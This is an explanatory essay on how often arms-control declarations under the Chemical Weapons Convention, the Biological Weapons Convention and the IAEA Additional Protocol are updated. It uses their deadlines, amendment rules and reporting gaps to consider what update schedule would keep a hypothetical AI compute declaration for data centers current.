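# How often arms-control declarations are updated, and what schedule would keep AI compute declarations current

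## What a declaration is and why it goes out of date

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement in which a state, or sometimes a company, tells a treaty body or a regulator what it holds, does or plans. It may list a factory that makes certain chemicals, a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens or a plant that processes uranium. Inspectors and other governments need declarations so that they can compare what is found at a site with what was officially claimed. A declaration describes sites as they were on a particular date, so it goes out of date when they expand, close, change hands or switch products. Arms-control regimes therefore schedule regular updates, though their schedules differ considerably. AI computing capacity can change within months, so a system for declaring it would also need an update schedule, and its designers could draw on the experience of three long-running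 regimes.

### The three regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, forbids its States Parties (the states bound by it) to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they own. It also covers ordinary industry, because some chemicals with peaceful uses can be used as weapons or to make them. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, or schedules, and requires the most detail about Schedule 1 and the least about Schedule 3. Reports go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them. Article VI of the treaty text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, requires every State Party to make an initial declaration on relevant chemicals and facilities and then annual ones.

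The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. It created no inspectorate. In 1986 a conference of the States Parties agreed on confidence-building measures (CBMs), under which each state submits an annual CBM return on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The measures are a political commitment because they rest on conference decisions rather than the treaty text. A small United Nations office in Geneva receives the returns and passes them to the other States Parties. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), that office has no mandate to analyze them, so any checking must be done by other governments.

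The third regime is nuclear safeguards, run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a safeguards agreement, a state accounts for its nuclear material and admits inspectors. Under an Additional Protocol, the state also provides information about, and access to, every part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to the IAEA, states can choose whether to conclude a protocol, but it is legally binding once in force. The IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025.

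The protocol grew out of the failure of declarations in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered an extensive secret nuclear weapons program there. Annual inspections of the country's declared facilities had left it virtually undetected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Prompt updates keep the entries for listed sites current, but no update schedule can reveal a site that the state never listed.

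### Baseline, update, comparison

A state normally files an initial declaration, or baseline, soon after it joins a treaty, and amends it with later updates. How much the state must declare later depends on what the baseline contains. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) point out in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a state with no chemical weapons, no facilities for producing them and no chemical industry may never have to declare anything again.

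Declarations can be updated periodically or in response to events. A periodic update is due on a fixed date, whether or not anything has changed, while an event-driven update is due within a set time before or after a specified change. The CWC requires both. States make annual declarations, and they must also report any change in the list of chemicals they hold for riot control within 30 days.

An entry in a declaration stands until an update changes it. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) for the Additional Protocol, the agency assumes that an earlier entry is still valid if an update leaves it out. An old entry therefore counts as a claim about the present, even if no official has looked at it for a year.

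Inspectors and analysts then compare the claim with other evidence. The IAEA checks a state's declarations against one another and against other information, such as environmental samples or procurement data, and asks the state to explain any inconsistencies. Under the CWC, an inspector who finds an ambiguity during a visit has a right to clarification. Tanzman and Kellman describe a hypothetical case in which officials prepare an incomplete declaration for a plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical. Inspectors notice the inconsistency and may need to see other parts of the site to make sure that the plant holds no Schedule 1 chemicals.

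### How old is the information?

A simple example illustrates the terms that describe a declaration's timing. Suppose a state must declare a warehouse once a year. It reports the floor area as at 31 December and files on 31 March, the deadline. On 1 February, the owner enlarges the warehouse.

The reference date is the date that the declared facts describe, here 31 December. If the facts cover a period, the reference date is the last day of that period. The filing lag is the time between the reference date and the filing deadline, here 90 days. States need some lag because most of the facts are in the records of the companies and laboratories that run the sites. According to the IAEA's (2016) practical guide for the national authorities that report to it, an authority has to collect the information from a facility's records, process it, check it, format it and send it.

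The return that reaches the treaty body on 31 March honestly and correctly describes the situation on 31 December, but it has been out of date since the owner built the extension 58 days earlier. The next return, a year later, will be the first to show the extension, 423 days after it was built (ignoring leap years).

Declaration age is the time since the reference date of the latest declaration on file. It is 90 days when the state files and grows to 455 days just before the state files the next declaration. Readers of this annual declaration therefore always work with information between about three and fifteen months old, even though the state has met every deadline.

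An event-driven rule with a 30-day limit would have brought news of the extension by 3 March. But the annual return would have arrived four weeks later with the smaller December floor area, and a clerk who kept the most recent filing would have replaced the right figure with the wrong one. The clerk could have avoided this by comparing reference dates to see which figure was newer. The IAEA asks states to give both the date of preparation and the period covered at the top of each declaration, which is enough to put the entries in order.

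An out-of-date declaration makes it harder to tell honest sites from dishonest ones. Suppose an inspector visits the warehouse in June and finds it larger than declared. The owner has extended it lawfully and the state will report the change on time, but the mismatch looks the same as a hidden annex for forbidden work. A state that has built such an annex can also claim that it will report the change later, and the inspector cannot point to a missed deadline for another nine months.

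The more honest sites have changed since the reference date, the weaker a mismatch between a site and its declaration is as evidence of cheating. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that every site with something to hide fails to match its declaration. If 5 percent of honest sites have changed, a mismatch is twenty times as likely at a dishonest site as at an honest one. If half of the honest sites have changed, it is only twice as likely.

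Tanzman and Kellman describe a similar loss in trade figures. The OPCW can follow up ambiguities in states' reports of their imports and exports of a chemical, one of which may result from a real violation. But if many states report late or inaccurately, the evidence could be "lost in the noise". They add that a state under suspicion can point to a long record of verified declarations and perhaps settle the matter without a challenge inspection, which is one demanded by another State Party. These examples are hypothetical and come from a seminar paper written to persuade officials to report on time, so they show how the harm could occur but not how often it has.

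### Stocks, flows and plans

Declarations contain three kinds of fact, which go out of date differently: a stock (a state of affairs on a date), a flow (a quantity over a period) and a plan. In nuclear accounting, states report these in separate documents. According to the IAEA, a state files a listing of the nuclear material physically present at a plant (a stock), reports of the changes in that inventory (flows) and advance notifications of imports and exports (plans).

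A stock figure becomes wrong at the first change after the reference date and stays wrong until somebody corrects it. The total can mislead even when it is right, because a store that sends out ten drums of one chemical and takes in ten of another still has the same number of drums.

A figure for a flow over a completed year stays true unless the original count was wrong, but it becomes less useful as a guide to the present. Under the CWC, for example, states declare how much of each Schedule 2 chemical their plants produced in the previous calendar year. A plant that made 120 tonnes last year may have made 10 tonnes every month, or it may have stood idle until November and then made 60 tonnes in each of the last two months. In the second case, it entered the new year producing at six times the rate that the annual total suggests.

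Plans can go out of date before the period they cover begins, because an order is cancelled or a building is delayed. The earlier a state has to file, the more time there is for plans to change. A plan's reference date is in the future, so the useful measure is the time since the state drew it up, not declaration age. A plan is easy to test once its period is over. The OPCW's treaty text provides for such a test of plans to destroy chemical weapons by requiring the state to submit a detailed plan before each annual destruction period and a declaration afterwards on how it carried the plan out.

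Stocks and flows can also check each other, since

closing stock = opening stock + additions − removals.

If a state reports all three terms for the same period, inspectors can check that the equation balances. They can also use the equation to bring an old stock figure up to date. States typically send the IAEA their inventory changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, so the agency can work out what a plant should now hold without waiting for the next physical count. This only works if the list of changes starts from the date of the stock figure. If the opening stock is dated 31 December and the list of deliveries starts on 1 February, any deliveries made in January are missing.

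### What an AI compute declaration would contain

As of October 2026, no treaty requires states to declare their AI computing capacity. The three regimes cover chemicals, biological activities and the nuclear fuel cycle, and a data center as such falls under none of them. If states did agree on an AI compute declaration, it would state the AI chips (the specialized processors that train and run AI models), computing capacity and power at a site or in a country. Its core entries would all be stocks, which are true on the reference date but could change the next day.

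| Entry | What would put it out of date |
|---|---|
| AI chips, by type and number | Deliveries, retirements, transfers between sites |
| Installed computing capacity | Any change in the number or the mix of chips |
| Power supply, in megawatts | A new grid connection or new generators on site |
| Location and boundaries of the site | A new building, or an extension across the old boundary |
| Operator | A sale, a lease or a change of tenant |

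A fuller declaration could add flows, such as chips delivered or electricity used in a quarter, and plans, such as chips on order and data halls under construction.

Capacity must be defined before it can be declared, and the CWC offers a precedent. The OPCW's text defines a plant's production capacity as its nameplate capacity, which is the output demonstrated in test runs under the best conditions, or as the theoretical design figure if there is no nameplate figure. For a data center, the equivalent would be the rated speed of each type of chip multiplied by the number installed, added up over all types. This figure would change only when the hardware changed. A figure for computing work actually done would be a flow, rising and falling with each week's workload.

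The list by type matters as much as the total. Suppose a government files a return on 31 March that lists 20,000 chips at a site as at 31 December. By the filing date, the site has removed 1,000 of those chips and installed 6,000 of a newer model that runs twice as fast. It now has 25,000 chips, 25 percent more than the return lists, but its computing capacity has grown by 55 percent because the 6,000 new chips do the work of 12,000 old ones.

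## The Chemical Weapons Convention's yearly cycle: forecast, amendment and report

For each calendar year, a State Party to the CWC files a forecast of its chemical industry's activities before the year begins and a report after it ends. The forecast is called the annual declaration on anticipated activities (ADAA), and the report is called the annual declaration on past activities (ADPA). If a plant plans more work after the state files the forecast, the state usually has to amend it. The rules are in Parts VI to IX of the treaty's Verification Annex, which covers declarations and inspections in detail. The deadlines for activities in 2026 are as follows.

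| Deadline | What the state files | Verification Annex |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | Forecast for Schedule 1 facilities | Part VI, paragraphs 16 and 20 |
| 1 November 2025 | Forecast for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites | Parts VII and VIII, paragraph 4(c) |
| Five days before the activity begins | Amendment for work planned since the forecast at Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites | Parts VII and VIII, paragraph 4(c) |
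| 31 March 2027 | Report on Schedule 1 facilities | Part VI, paragraphs 15 and 19 |
| 31 March 2027 | Report on Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plant sites, with national totals | Parts VII and VIII, paragraphs 2(b) and 4(b) |
| 31 March 2027 | Update to the list of other chemical production facilities | Part IX, paragraph 3 |

The cycles overlap. The forecast for 2027 is due five months before the report on 2026, so officials have to prepare it without full figures for 2026.

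### Forecasts

The cycle begins with forecasts for Schedule 1 chemicals, which are due 90 days before the year starts. For each chemical, the state gives the quantity it expects to produce and the purpose, and describes any changes it expects to make to the facility during the year. A state may make these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may never hold more than one tonne of them in total for those purposes. Few states make them. According to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025), 24 states had previously declared Schedule 1 facilities, and 21 of them met the October deadline.

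Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals have wider industrial uses, so states must declare plant sites only above a threshold. For Schedule 2 the threshold is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and it applies to production, processing and consumption. States must declare a site if one of its plants exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to exceed it in the next year. For Schedule 3 the threshold is 30 tonnes of production in either the previous year or the next one.

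These forecasts are due 60 days before the year begins, so the deadline for 2026 was 1 November 2025 (OPCW, *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Anticipated Activities*, 2025). Schedule 2 forecasts must be more exact than Schedule 3 forecasts. A Schedule 2 forecast gives the tonnage that the site expects to produce, process or consume, and the periods in which it expects to do so. A Schedule 3 forecast gives no periods and places production in one of five ranges, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest more than 100,000 tonnes.

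### Amendments

A forecast filed on 1 November covers work that may begin up to 14 months later. The treaty therefore requires states to declare any additional activity at a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant site at least five days before it begins. The States Parties decided in May 1997 what counts as additional. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a guide for officials who prepare declarations, reprints the decision and explains how to apply it.

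| Change after the forecast | Schedule 2 plant site | Schedule 3 plant site |
|---|---|---|
| An undeclared plant starts work above the threshold | Amend | Amend |
| A declared plant adds another chemical from the same schedule | Amend | Amend |
| A new type of activity or a new purpose | Amend | Amend |
| A larger quantity for the year | Amend for any increase | Amend only if production moves into a higher range |
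| Work outside the declared three-month period | Amend | No duty, because the forecast gives no periods |
| A smaller quantity or a cancelled run | Wait for the report | Wait for the report |
| A new name, owner or address | Wait for the next declaration due | Wait for the next declaration due |

Almost all the changes that require an amendment are additions. If a plant stops work altogether, the OPCW encourages the state to report this at once, but doing so is voluntary. A forecast can therefore overstate a plant's activity for the rest of the year without the state breaking any rules.

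The five-day rule does not apply to Schedule 1 facilities, although they handle the chemicals of most concern. The OPCW acknowledges that a facility can hardly predict which of these chemicals it will need, and in what quantities. It strongly recommends that states amend their forecasts when plans change, but many do not. Inspectors may then find a chemical that was not in the forecast and is not yet due to appear in an annual report. They record it as an "undeclared" Schedule 1 chemical, even though the state has missed no deadline. Part VI partly covers this gap by putting these facilities under systematic inspection and allowing monitoring with on-site instruments.

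### Duties triggered by events

States must give 180 days' notice before a new Schedule 1 facility begins operating and before a planned change to an existing one, under paragraphs 13, 14, 17 and 18 of Part VI. Transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between states require shorter notice.

The OPCW lists changes that states should report the full 180 days in advance, including a new operator, an added or removed room, structural work that alters the floor plan, and a new reaction vessel larger than 5 litres. If a laboratory replaces a broken vessel with an identical one, the state can mention the replacement in its annual report, since nobody can foresee a breakdown six months ahead. The OPCW also says that some states have altered facilities with much less than 180 days' notice, or none.

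The notice period also prevents a state from immediately closing off part of a facility by redrawing its boundary. If the state removes a room from the declared area, inspectors keep their right to enter it for 180 days after the notice. The same applies to a whole facility that the state no longer wants to count as Schedule 1.

A state must update its declaration of riot control agents within 30 days after a change takes effect, but it does not have to renew the declaration each year. The declaration lists the name, structural formula and registry number of each chemical, not the quantity held, so the state has nothing new to declare when a police force buys more of an agent it already holds.

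Each notice period suits the kind of change it covers. A new laboratory takes months to plan and equip, while a factory may arrange an extra production run within weeks. Buying a riot control agent matters less, so it does little harm if the OPCW learns of it afterwards.

### Reports on the past year

States have 90 days after the year ends to file an annual declaration of past activities (ADPA). For a Schedule 2 plant site, the ADPA gives the total quantity of each chemical that the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. For a Schedule 3 site, it again gives a production range. The state also files national totals for both schedules, with imports and exports broken down by partner country.

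A Schedule 1 report has to be much more detailed. It covers production, consumption, receipts and shipments, and gives both the quantity stored at the end of the year and the largest quantity stored at any time during the year. The second figure is useful because the year-end figure alone would miss a stock that built up in the spring and was gone by December.

Part IX covers a fourth group, "other chemical production facilities". These are plant sites that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, or that have a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a single such chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Some could perhaps be converted to make weapons, but they are not declared for making a listed chemical. States list these sites and update the list each year, but do not file a forecast.

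This may be because the treaty's criteria put a site on the list for what it produced last year, regardless of its plans. Its entry contains little more than its owner, location, main activities, approximate number of plants and production range, so a forecast would seldom differ from last year's entry. Without a forecast, however, notice of new sites is slow. A site that starts up in January 2026 and passes 200 tonnes in February need not appear on the list until the end of March 2027, about 13 months later.

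Out-of-date entries also waste inspections, because the OPCW selects sites from the list at random. It used to visit a significant number of sites that no longer needed to be declared. Some governments had left closed sites out of their updates, assuming that this removed them from the list, but the OPCW treats a site without an update as unchanged. In 2008 the OPCW recommended that states replace the whole list every year. Most did so, and on average states now replace 99 percent of the entries each year. The number of unnecessary inspections has fallen since then.

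### One plant's year

Suppose a plant makes a chemical from part B of Schedule 2, for which the declaration threshold is 1 tonne a year and the threshold for routine inspections is 10 tonnes. The plant expects to make 5 tonnes in 2026, all between February and April, and its government includes this in the forecast it files on 1 November 2025.

On 10 June 2026 the manager accepts a new order and plans a second run of 7 tonnes, to begin on 6 July. The government must declare the run by 1 July. Any increase in the year's quantity would require an amendment, and so would work outside the February-to-April period. The second run also requires one because it takes the year's total to 12 tonnes, over the inspection threshold.

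The second run yields slightly less than planned, and the plant finishes the year with 11.6 tonnes. Its government reports this total by 31 March 2027. The small difference from the amended forecast has an innocent explanation, the lower yield, which inspectors can check in the plant's records.

If the plant had only changed its name in June, the government could have waited until 1 November, when the forecast for 2027 was due, to report it. If a customer had cancelled an order that month and the plant had made 3 tonnes in the year instead of 5, the government could have waited until the following March to report the lower figure.

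Because of the amendment, the OPCW learns of the larger quantity about nine months earlier: five days before the second run begins, instead of on 31 March 2027, 268 days after it began. The OPCW could in principle have inspectors at the plant on the first day of the run, because it need give only 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 site. At a Schedule 3 site it must give 120 hours' notice, which takes up the whole five days.

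### Earlier deadlines for companies

The treaty sets deadlines for governments, but the figures come from companies, so each government has to set earlier deadlines for its companies. Under the United States' Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations, companies report on the past year by 28 February and submit their forecasts by 3 September. They must declare any additional activity 15 days before it begins.

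An American company therefore has 59 days after the end of the year to compile its report, and the government has the remaining 31 to check and combine the returns. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 forecasts, the government has 59 days to do the same, so a forecast may already be two months old when it reaches The Hague. A plan submitted on 3 September 2025 extends to the end of December 2026, almost 16 months later.

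The 15-day rule also limits when a plant can start a new run. In the example above, an American manager who accepted the order on 10 June would have to declare the new run by 21 June. If the order came on 25 June, the run could not lawfully begin until 10 July. The company has to give 15 days' notice, but the US government can take up to ten of those days to notify the OPCW.

Officials spend some of this time finding mistakes. The OPCW warns that companies may report trade for their fiscal year instead of the calendar year, or report the amount on their import licences when they imported less. It also describes plants whose status changed without staff telling the government. A later deadline for companies would leave officials less time to catch such errors. Under a 2007 decision, states that expect to miss a deadline should tell the OPCW as early as possible.

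### What the pairing catches and what it misses

The forecast allows inspectors to plan a visit while production is under way. Without it, the OPCW might not hear of a batch made on 1 January 2026 until 31 March 2027, 454 days later, by which time the plant might have used or sold all of it. The treaty also requires a report because a forecast cannot show whether the plant kept to its plans.

Comparing the two declarations exposes some mistakes and some careless cheating. If the government in the example had reported 11.6 tonnes in March without amending its forecast of 5 tonnes, the missing amendment would have been obvious. But if a plant hid the second run from both declarations, both would list 5 tonnes. To find the other 6.6 tonnes, inspectors would need separate evidence, such as the plant's records or a sample.

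Trade figures provide some outside evidence, because the importing and exporting states both report the same shipment. The OPCW compares their totals and asks both governments to explain any difference. The yearly cutoff can create a difference even when both reports are correct. If a cargo leaves one country in December and reaches another in January, the exporter counts it in one year and the importer in the next. The OPCW lists such shipments as a regular cause of mismatches.

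The reports also don't show when work took place. A Schedule 2 forecast gives periods, but the ADPA gives only the total for the year. The figure of 11.6 tonnes doesn't show whether the second run was in July or October. Inspectors have a right to see the relevant records at a Schedule 2 site, but they need the state's agreement at a Schedule 3 site.

A plant can avoid amendments by keeping its forecast vague. The 1997 decision notes that plants are likely to build a margin into their figures. A plant that expects to make 5 tonnes of its Schedule 2 chemical can forecast 9 and then nearly double its output without filing an amendment. The 10-tonne inspection threshold gives it a reason not to pad the figure further. Schedule 3 plants have even more room because they declare a range. A plant that declares 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes could increase its output ninefold, from 1,100 tonnes to 9,900,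 and stay within that range.

States accepted some of this vagueness deliberately. The decision allows a Schedule 2 plant to give its working periods to within three months and does not necessarily require it to list each production run. The stated purpose was flexibility and fewer amendments. That is a reasonable compromise for an industry with thousands of routine production runs, but it makes the forecast less useful to an inspector choosing which day to visit.

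The OPCW reports that many amendments arrive later than the five-day rule requires. In many cases it discovers the extra activity only when it receives the ADPA or during an inspection, which can disrupt its inspection planning. It then loses the early warning that the rule is meant to provide, although the ADPA still records the activity.

Schedule 2 reports are also weak because the treaty does not require them to state the quantity in store. The OPCW therefore cannot check whether stocks and flows balance, whereas the annual reports for Schedule 1 facilities contain all the figures needed to do so. A regime meant to verify stocks would have to follow the Schedule 1 model.

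The most serious gap for AI compute is that the amendment rules mainly cover changes to what a Schedule 2 plant plans to make, although the plant also declares its production capacity. If a declared plant installs a larger reactor in June but does not plan to raise production that year, the 1997 decision appears to require no amendment, and the plant can wait until its next annual declaration to report the new capacity. If an AI compute declaration copied the CWC's list of changes that require an amendment, a data center could double its chips and leave the old figure on file for months.

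## The Additional Protocol's annual, quarterly and on-request reports

The Additional Protocol comes closer than the CWC to tracking capacity, because it requires states to report on buildings, workshops and equipment as well as on what they produce. Each state's protocol is based on the Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in May 1997. Article 2 of the model lists the information a state must provide, and Article 3 sets the deadlines.

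| Article 3 | Deadline | Information, with its place in Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force | Initial declaration: research linked to the state, a.(i); buildings on nuclear sites, a.(iii); manufacturing, a.(iv); mines and ore-processing plants, a.(v); stocks of uranium and thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, a.(vi)(a); nuclear material exempt from safeguards, a.(vii); ten-year plans, a.(x); certain private research, b.(i) |
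| b | 15 May each year | Updates of the initial declaration for the previous calendar year |
| c | 15 May each year | Last year's exports and imports of the less pure uranium and thorium for non-nuclear uses, a.(vi)(b) and (c) |
| d | Within 60 days of the end of each quarter | Exports of the equipment and non-nuclear material in Annex II, a.(ix)(a) |
| e | 180 days before the work begins | Further processing of certain nuclear waste, a.(viii) |
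| e | 15 May each year | Last year's changes in the location of that waste, a.(viii) |
| f | As the state and the IAEA agree | Extra information on a plant's operations, a.(ii) |
| g | Within 60 days of a request | Confirmation of an import that another state has reported as an export, a.(ix)(b) |

### The annual reports

A state's initial declaration is a set of documents, one for each item and one for each nuclear site. According to the IAEA's 2004 guidelines, a state with five sites would normally file twelve. The state chooses the reference date, and the guidelines suggest 31 December if that date falls within the 180-day filing period. Choosing 31 December delays the first annual update by a year. If a protocol enters into force on 1 September 2026, for example, the state files its initial declaration by 28 February 2027, describing the situation on 31 December 2026. Its first update,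 which covers 2027, is due on 15 May 2028, 501 days after the reference date.

Later updates follow a similar schedule. States have until 15 May, 135 days after the end of the year, to file. This is 45 days more than under the CWC, so the declaration's age rises from 135 days to about 500 before the next update arrives. States may file earlier, and they may send corrections and additions at any time. The IAEA encourages early filing to avoid "a sudden flood of data on 15 May".

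When an entry changes, the state sends the whole entry again with a reference to the old one. If a research project stopped during the year, the state sends one last entry to report that it has ended. Otherwise, the old entry would still count as valid.

Much of the annual information is approximate. Annex I lists 15 kinds of manufacturing and construction, such as assembling gas centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) and making control rods for reactors. The state describes the "scale of operations" at each location that does such work. The IAEA's staff had wanted figures for annual production and production capacity. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), the United States argued that a gross disparity between the two figures might point to undeclared nuclear activities. Germany replied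 that order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough, and Brazil wanted to drop both figures. States settled on "scale of operations" without discussing what it meant.

A rough description stays accurate longer than an exact count, so an annual update is easier to defend. But it also lets a factory expand without reporting the change, as the CWC's Schedule 3 ranges do.

States must also declare their general plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. The IAEA's 1996 draft had asked each state to specify its own planning period, such as five or ten years. A fixed period makes successive plans easier to compare. Plans filed in May 2027 and May 2028 have nine years in common, so any project that was added, delayed or dropped should be easy to spot.

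### Notice, agreement and request

Some nuclear waste contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a form so hard to recover that the IAEA no longer applies safeguards to it. A state must give 180 days' notice before processing such waste further, since processing might recover material that could be used in weapons. If the state only moves the waste, it gives the new location in its annual report, due the following 15 May. The 1996 draft would have required 180 days' notice for both.

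Clause f allows a state and the IAEA to agree on a separate schedule for reporting on a particular plant's operations. The information might include crane movements, transfers of empty fuel casks or maintenance dates. If inspectors have it in advance, they can combine it with unannounced inspections and cover more of the nuclear material. The IAEA expects such arrangements to save work for both sides, but no state has to accept one.

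When the IAEA asks, a state must not only confirm imports but also clarify its declarations and make every reasonable effort to describe activities at places near a nuclear site. Article 3 sets no deadline in days for these clarifications and descriptions.

### How exports got a quarterly deadline

The idea of a quarterly deadline for reporting exports is older than the protocol. In January 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's staff proposed that states report their stocks, production, exports and imports of sensitive equipment. Canada and the United States objected to reporting production, and Japan opposed the whole proposal. In May the staff dropped stocks and production, and proposed that states report every export and import within 60 days of the end of the quarter in which it took place. In 1993 the Board endorsed a voluntary reporting system.

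The staff's 1996 draft of the Additional Protocol set a single deadline, 31 March, for both exports and the other annual information. A committee of member states then negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997. According to the IAEA, representatives of 61 states attended its first meetings. The final version returned exports to the quarterly deadline of 1992 and moved the annual deadline 45 days later, to 15 May.

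| Text | Exports of listed equipment | Buildings, manufacturing and research |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of May 1992 | Within 60 days of the quarter's end | Not covered |
| Draft of May 1996 | 31 March each year | 31 March each year |
| Final text of May 1997 | Within 60 days of the quarter's end | 15 May each year |

In an outline that accompanied the 1996 draft, the IAEA's staff reasoned that states should update their declarations annually because almost all of the information was subject to change. That explains why states have to update their declarations but not why once a year is enough. The staff also wrote that the declaration balanced the benefits of more information against the burden of regularly providing it. Neither point explains why exports ended up with a shorter cycle, since the same draft made export reports due on the annual date too.

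Rosenthal and colleagues' chapter on exports gives no reason for the change. It recounts long arguments about which items states should report and whether they should report export licences or actual shipments, but leaves the due dates to a separate volume.

One possible explanation is that exports are easier to find. A firm that sells this kind of equipment abroad usually needs an export licence, so its government already has a record of the sale. Research and manufacturing may leave no such record. Kovacic, Cain and colleagues (2017), in *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, point out that a government may be unaware of a university laboratory working on the fuel cycle or a private company making parts for a nuclear plant. They suggest that national authorities might check general news weekly and search scientific publications more thoroughly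 once a year. Their paper promotes software and training from their own laboratories, so they have some interest in stressing the difficulty. But negotiators in the 1990s also noted that much of this activity was in private firms outside normal nuclear regulation.

Another possible explanation is that exports are more urgent to report. Exported equipment moves to a different country, where the IAEA may need to ask about it before it becomes hard to trace, while a new workshop will probably still be at the same address a year later. Both explanations fit the final deadlines, but they are guesses about what the negotiators intended.

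### Monthly accounts and early design information

States report faster on nuclear material itself, under the older agreement that the protocol supplements. This is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement because it covers all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use. The state must report each inventory change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurs. For example, it must report a uranium shipment of 10 February by 30 March, 48 days later. If the state is on time, every change reaches the IAEA within 60 days. The state must also send a special report without delay if an unusual incident suggests a loss of material above an agreed limit.

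The short cycle fits the agreement's purpose. In the first volume of the same negotiating history, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) describe that purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons. A state cannot make a nuclear weapon without such material, however many centrifuges or workshops it has. Nuclear material is also easier to move than a building, since a container of plutonium can leave a plant in an afternoon.

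The IAEA needs information about a new nuclear plant long before there is any material to count. States once had to provide a plant's design no later than 180 days before it was due to receive its first nuclear material. In 1992 the Board asked for much earlier notice. Under the resulting rule, modified Code 3.1, a state provides preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorizes construction. Rosenthal and colleagues regard the 1992 change as the most important improvement the IAEA could make quickly under its existing powers.

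The difference can be years. If a government approves a plant on 1 June 2026 and expects the first nuclear material on 1 June 2031, the old rule would have let it put off informing the IAEA until 3 December 2030, when the plant might be almost finished. The modified rule would require it to notify the agency in June 2026. Inspectors would then have time to plan their equipment and visits, and an undeclared construction site would itself be evidence of a violation.

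Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 but suspended it in March 2007, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA maintained that a state could not suspend the rule on its own. Iran applied the rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021, and the IAEA raised the same objection.

### One firm, two deadlines

The protocol's deadlines can be far apart. Suppose a firm makes reactor control rods. Annex I covers their manufacture and Annex II covers their export. On 10 February 2026 the firm exports 24 rods to a reactor in another country, and on 1 March it opens a second workshop at a new address. Both governments have a protocol in force and file on the last permitted day.

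The IAEA learns of the export on 30 May 2026, 109 days after the rods leave. It learns of the workshop on 15 May 2027, 440 days after it opens. The annual update due on 15 May 2026 covers 2025, so it doesn't include the workshop.

The reporting delay depends on when in the reporting period an event occurs. An export made on the last day of a quarter is reported to the IAEA within 60 days, while the report of one made on the first day can take five months. The delay varies much more for items reported annually.

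| Event | Deadline | Delay if the state files on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material enters or leaves a plant | 30 days after the end of the month | 30 to 60 days |
| A firm exports listed equipment | 60 days after the end of the quarter | 60 to 151 days |
| A workshop opens or a research project begins | 15 May of the following year | 135 to about 500 days |

The longest possible delay is almost a year longer for a workshop than for an export. Only 75 days of this difference come from the longer filing lag, and the rest comes from the longer reporting period. Asking for annual returns sooner after the end of the year would therefore close only a small part of the gap.

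Different deadlines can also make an honest state look suspicious. Suppose the new workshop exports its first 30 rods on 20 April. The government reports them by 29 August, but the workshop remains undeclared for another 259 days. To the IAEA, the country may appear to be exporting more rods than its declared factories could make, which could also be a sign of a hidden factory. The government can prevent the misunderstanding by declaring the workshop early or adding a note to the export report. If it does neither, the IAEA can ask for clarification. A regime that compares quarterly figures with annual ones will need a similar way to update the older figures.

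### Matching an export with an import

The export report gives the identity and quantity of the rods, where the buyer intends to use them and the date of export. If the IAEA asks the importing state on 15 June 2026 to confirm these details, the state has until 14 August to answer, which is 185 days after the rods left the exporting country.

If the importing state confirms 24 rods, the two reports match. If it confirms only 20, the IAEA knows which shipment to investigate. The missing four may have gone to a third country, or the exporting government may have copied the wrong figure from an invoice. Both governments report on the same shipment, so the year-end mismatches in the CWC's trade totals do not arise.

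The staff's early drafts had gone further, asking states to report export licences and, where the information was available, actual exports and imports. China pointed out that a licence did not prove anything had been shipped, and the final text requires states to report actual exports. Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain wanted to delete import reports. The United States suggested that states provide trade information only when the IAEA requested it. The compromise resembled an idea the European Community had put forward in 1992, when it noted that many countries had no system for licensing imports of such equipment.

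The compromise spares importing states from reporting regularly, but it weakens the check. The IAEA automatically receives only the exporter's account. If the exporting state omits a shipment, the IAEA has no entry to ask about, and the importing state has no duty to mention it unprompted. A state without a protocol has no duty under Article 3 to confirm anything. The exporting state does not have to tell the importing government about the sale, although Rosenthal and colleagues note that doing so would make confirmation easier. The protocol also does not provide for systematic verification of exports.

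The confirmation procedure works well for checking a declared sale but poorly for finding an undeclared one. The CWC's two-sided trade reports can expose an undeclared sale.

### A different clock for each kind of item

Nuclear safeguards show that a single regime can set different reporting intervals for different kinds of items. States report nuclear material monthly because it is essential to a weapon and easy to move. They report exported equipment quarterly. They report buildings and workshops annually because these change more slowly and are hard to remove. States must also give advance notice of steps that would be difficult to reverse, such as building a nuclear plant or processing old waste.

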